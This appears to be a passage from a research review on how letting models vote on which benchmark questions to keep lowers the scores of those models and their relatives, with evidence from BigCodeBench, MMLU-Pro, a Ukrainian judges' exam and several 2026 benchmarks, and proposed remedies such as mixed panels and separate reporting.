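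With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. The loss shrank to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 models and to 1.03 on MMLU with 64.

Larger panels reduce the penalty because fewer questions depend on a single vote. In a panel of eight, the other seven models can give anywhere from zero to seven correct answers. If the questions were spread evenly over these eight possibilities, one in eight would depend on the eighth model's vote. In a panel of 96, it would be one in 96. BigCodeBench was close to this pattern, as a panel 12 times as large cut the penalty to about a tenth. On MMLU the penalty fell more slowly, to about a sixth with a panel eight times as large.

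BigCodeBench presents each task in two versions, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a short instruction. Eight models could therefore vote on the questions with their answers to one version and then be scored on the other. These panel members lost 1.24 points on the version not used for voting, compared with 4.05 on the version that was. Ten models that never voted hardly changed, so 1.22 of those 1.24 points were specific to the panel's members. At other panel sizes, too, the members' penalty on answers not used for voting was about a third of their penalty on the answers that were.

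About two-thirds of the loss was tied to the particular answers used as votes to choose the questions, as expected from regression to the mean. The new wording also changes the task slightly, so more of the penalty might remain in a retest with identical wording.

A model can lose points when related models vote on which questions to keep, even if it doesn't vote itself. For each of seven model lines, such as Qwen and Mistral, the researcher built panels of eight with four members from that line, and matching panels with only one. Other models from the line, which never voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the questions kept by the concentrated panels than on those kept by the matching panels, after allowing for changes in the scores of unrelated models of similar ability. The loss was detectable in six of the seven lines, but in all seven it was below one point, the minimum the researcher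 had set in advance for a material effect.

### Rankings on MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard

Random panels show how much having a vote lowers a model's score on average, but a published benchmark contains one selection made by one panel. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU from 2024, the builders removed every question that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model. A later review removed more questions.

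The researcher matched the text of the questions and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 had survived. Five of the eight filter models have stored answers to the full set. These five lost an average of 1.68 more points on the surviving questions than models of similar overall accuracy did. The larger Llama 2 model lost 5.36 extra points and the smaller 2.02. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B each lost about one, and Yi-6B gained about one.

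The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, with up to ten answer options. The filter models lost an average of 1.57 extra points on that version, but about 14% of comparison groups of other models lost at least as much.

The researcher also checked how often two models swapped ranks between the full set and the surviving questions. For comparison, the last column gives the number of swaps on random selections of the same size.

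| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that swapped | Swaps on random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five filter models and 70 models not derived from them | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Those scoring at least 30% on the surviving questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Most of the swaps in rank were among models that scored close to chance. Thirty-one models had scored below 40% on the full set, and all of them scored between 24% and 27% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%. Their order is mostly luck. Among the 35 models that stayed above 30%, seven pairs swapped, no more than on a random selection of questions. The researcher chose the 30% cut-off after running the analysis, so this result is a little less firm. No swap in either group was large enough to be statistically significant.

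The result changed when the researcher added 79 models derived from the filter models. Of 11,781 model pairs, 36 then showed a statistically established reversal. In each, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, the model family that supplied half the votes.

Harder questions alone do not explain this. The researcher drew random sets of questions with nearly the same difficulty as the surviving questions and the same distribution of correct answer letters. The researcher then compared 770 pairs of models, each with one descendant of the smaller Llama 2 model and one unrelated model. On the random sets, 34 to 44 pairs swapped places, compared with 315 on the surviving questions. This is the best evidence from a published benchmark that selection hurts the relatives of the models that voted. It is not conclusive, because the published data do not show whether the filter or the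 review removed each question.

BigCodeBench-Hard is a much smaller set of 148 tasks, which its builders chose partly because fewer than half of a panel of models solved them. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 swapped places between the full benchmark and the hard set. Picking 148 tasks at random would produce between 615 and 975 swaps, because a short test reorders models with close scores however its tasks are chosen.

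### Why a weaker filter does not hold back a stronger model

In Ovcharov's study of Ukraine's examination for judges, the filter removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on the rest without seeing the question.

A model can do this because of how the options are worded. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor" everyday transactions, and one wrong option differs only in replacing "minor" with "various". A model with good knowledge of Ukraine's civil code can identify the real legal phrase without seeing the question, while one with less knowledge may rate both phrases as plausible.

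The filter deletes a question only if Haiku detects such a giveaway, so any that Haiku misses remain available to a model with more legal knowledge. GPT-5.6's score is what a model would get if it identified the correct option in about 35% of the remaining questions and chose at random on the others. For the deleted questions, the same calculation gives about 72%. The filter therefore removed many of the giveaways that GPT-5.6 could use, but not all of them.

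Some models score above 25% without recognising anything. The correct option comes first in 29% of the remaining questions, so a model that always answers A would score 29%. Ovcharov calculated what each model would earn from its preference for certain letters:

score from habit = sum over the four letters of (share of the model's answers × share of correct answers)

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Score from habit | Difference |
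|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

(Because of rounding, one row is off by 0.1.)

Llama 3.1 8B answers A to 92% of the questions, which accounts for nearly all of its score. Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the top four in the table score more than about three points above what they would get from how often they pick each letter. These four come from three companies, so the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6 is not specific to those two models.

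Memorisation does not seem to explain the high scores, although the questions and answers have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so these models may have seen some of the questions. But when they had to answer without seeing the question, they did no better on those items than on others.

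Haiku had the largest drop only when the question was hidden, the format in which its answers had been used as votes on which items to keep. In that format, it scored about 60 points lower on the kept items than on the deleted ones, and no other model's gap was larger than 42 points. With the question visible, Haiku scored 23 points lower on the kept items, while Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from other companies, scored 25 to 28 points lower. These four gaps are too close to rank with such small samples, but they agree with the BigCodeBench result that most of the drop is specific to the answers used as votes.

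The study covers one examination and one filter model, so it does not show that every filter fails against every stronger model. A filter presumably misses more when the other model is much stronger and when the questions contain giveaways that take expert knowledge to notice.

### Studies that found little effect

Three other studies checked whether models gained or lost from helping to build a benchmark, and mostly found small effects.

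*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions, and five other models answered them. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two models refused, then built longer conversations around them and scored each reply for safety from 1 to 10.

The comparison included 15 models from the five families used for filtering and three models from other families. The Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, well above the outside models' 6.2. Qwen models scored 6.3, and Gemini and DeepSeek models both scored below the outside models. If taking part in the filter had given a family a large advantage, all five should have benefited. A model-level test found no significant difference (p = 0.30).

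This is weak evidence that the effect is absent, since only three models came from outside. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be almost zero or considerable. In a separate analysis that adjusted for each model's average score and each question's difficulty, Liu and colleagues did find that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on other conversations. The Gemini and Qwen families showed no clear difference.

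Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used an automated loop to find questions that lead a model to treat people differently by sex, race or religion. They ran the loop on six smaller models, then ranked nine other models on the 407 questions that passed a human check. Some of the nine shared a family with one of the six, but they did not give biased answers significantly more often to questions found with a model from their own family.

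The ranking also barely changed when Staab and colleagues raised or lowered the amount of bias a question had to provoke to be included, but it might have changed with different target models. With 407 questions spread over six targets and three attributes, there are only about 23 for each combination, too few to detect a small penalty.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations with an AI assistant, one of which contains a single planted flaw, and the judge has to identify the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each pair from the results of 21 judges, using a formula equivalent to the Rasch model. They dropped the hardest 5%, where mislabelled pairs were most common. This barely changed the rankings, which had a correlation of at least 0.997 with the originals.

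Removing 34 of the 686 pairs is very unlikely to have changed the judges' order. It can shift a judge's accuracy by at most about five points, and it tends to shift all the judges in the same direction because nearly all of them fail the hardest pairs.

Replacing the model that wrote the conversations had a much larger effect, but only on the two models involved. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.979. Tang and colleagues attribute the change to self-preference. A model may more easily detect a flaw it planted itself.

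### Why the results differ

Helping to build a benchmark can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which questions the builders keep. BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro keep questions that the panel tends to fail, so panel members should score lower. JMedEthicBench keeps questions that models refuse and counts a refusal as a success, so panel members should score higher, if anything. In RankJudge, the writer model has access to the type of flaw it planted, which is an advantage. Finding no penalty on JMedEthicBench and RankJudge therefore does not contradict the penalties on BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro.

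The selections also differ in how much they remove, which limits how much they can favour any model. The filter and review behind MMLU-Pro discarded more than half of the original questions, and BigCodeBench-Hard left out 87% of the tasks, while RankJudge's last step removed 5%.

The largest penalty falls on models whose own votes help choose the questions. It could not arise in Staab and colleagues' ranking, which included none of the models that guided the search. In JMedEthicBench, only Claude Sonnet 4 was in both the filter and the ranking, and it scored below its relative Claude Opus 4.1. The remaining penalty, on relatives of the models that choose the questions, was 0.66 points on BigCodeBench. Detecting an effect of that size took 1,140 tasks and results from more than a hundred models.

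Rankings can also hide a small, unfair penalty, because losing one or two points changes a model's rank only if a competitor is that close.

### Larger panels, mixed panels and separate reporting

The simplest remedy is a larger panel, which reduces the weight of each vote. It does not reduce the loss a member takes from having related models on the panel, because a larger random panel also contains more of them. On MMLU, the votes of related models lowered a member's score by 0.25 to 1.26 points, with no steady decline as panels grew. In a panel of 64, a member lost about 1.0 point from its own vote and another 0.6 from the votes of related models.

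Mixing model lines on the panel is a more direct way to deal with related models. The 0.66-point disadvantage came from comparing panels with four members of one line to panels with one, so spreading the seats across lines removes it. In the lines that gained a seat, non-voting models lost only 0.05 to 0.26 points in six of the seven comparisons and gained slightly in the other. ArenaBencher samples models at random for a similar purpose. The researcher did not test whether a mixed panel also ranks models more accurately.

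Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies, which would leave fewer questions, but did not try it. The study tested a different fix, replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A test-taker could still do better than guessing by avoiding the option that looked most like real law.

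A different question format avoided the problem without filtering. LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams, has options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its four-option items when the question text was hidden.

Builders can also keep the models that choose the questions out of the ranking, as Staab and colleagues did. This prevents any penalty from a model's own vote, but if smaller models do the search, a stronger model may find the selected questions easy, a risk that Ovcharov's study exposed. A test that challenges the strongest models probably needs strong models to choose its questions, and those are often the models people most want to compare.

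If models that helped choose the questions appear in the ranking, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* recommends listing them and their relatives separately. Builders should also publish the panel's members, the voting rule and each model's result on every question, and state whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote. If they are, a panel member's own vote can only have lowered its score. The direction and size of the effect have to be measured for relatives and for panel members scored on new answers.
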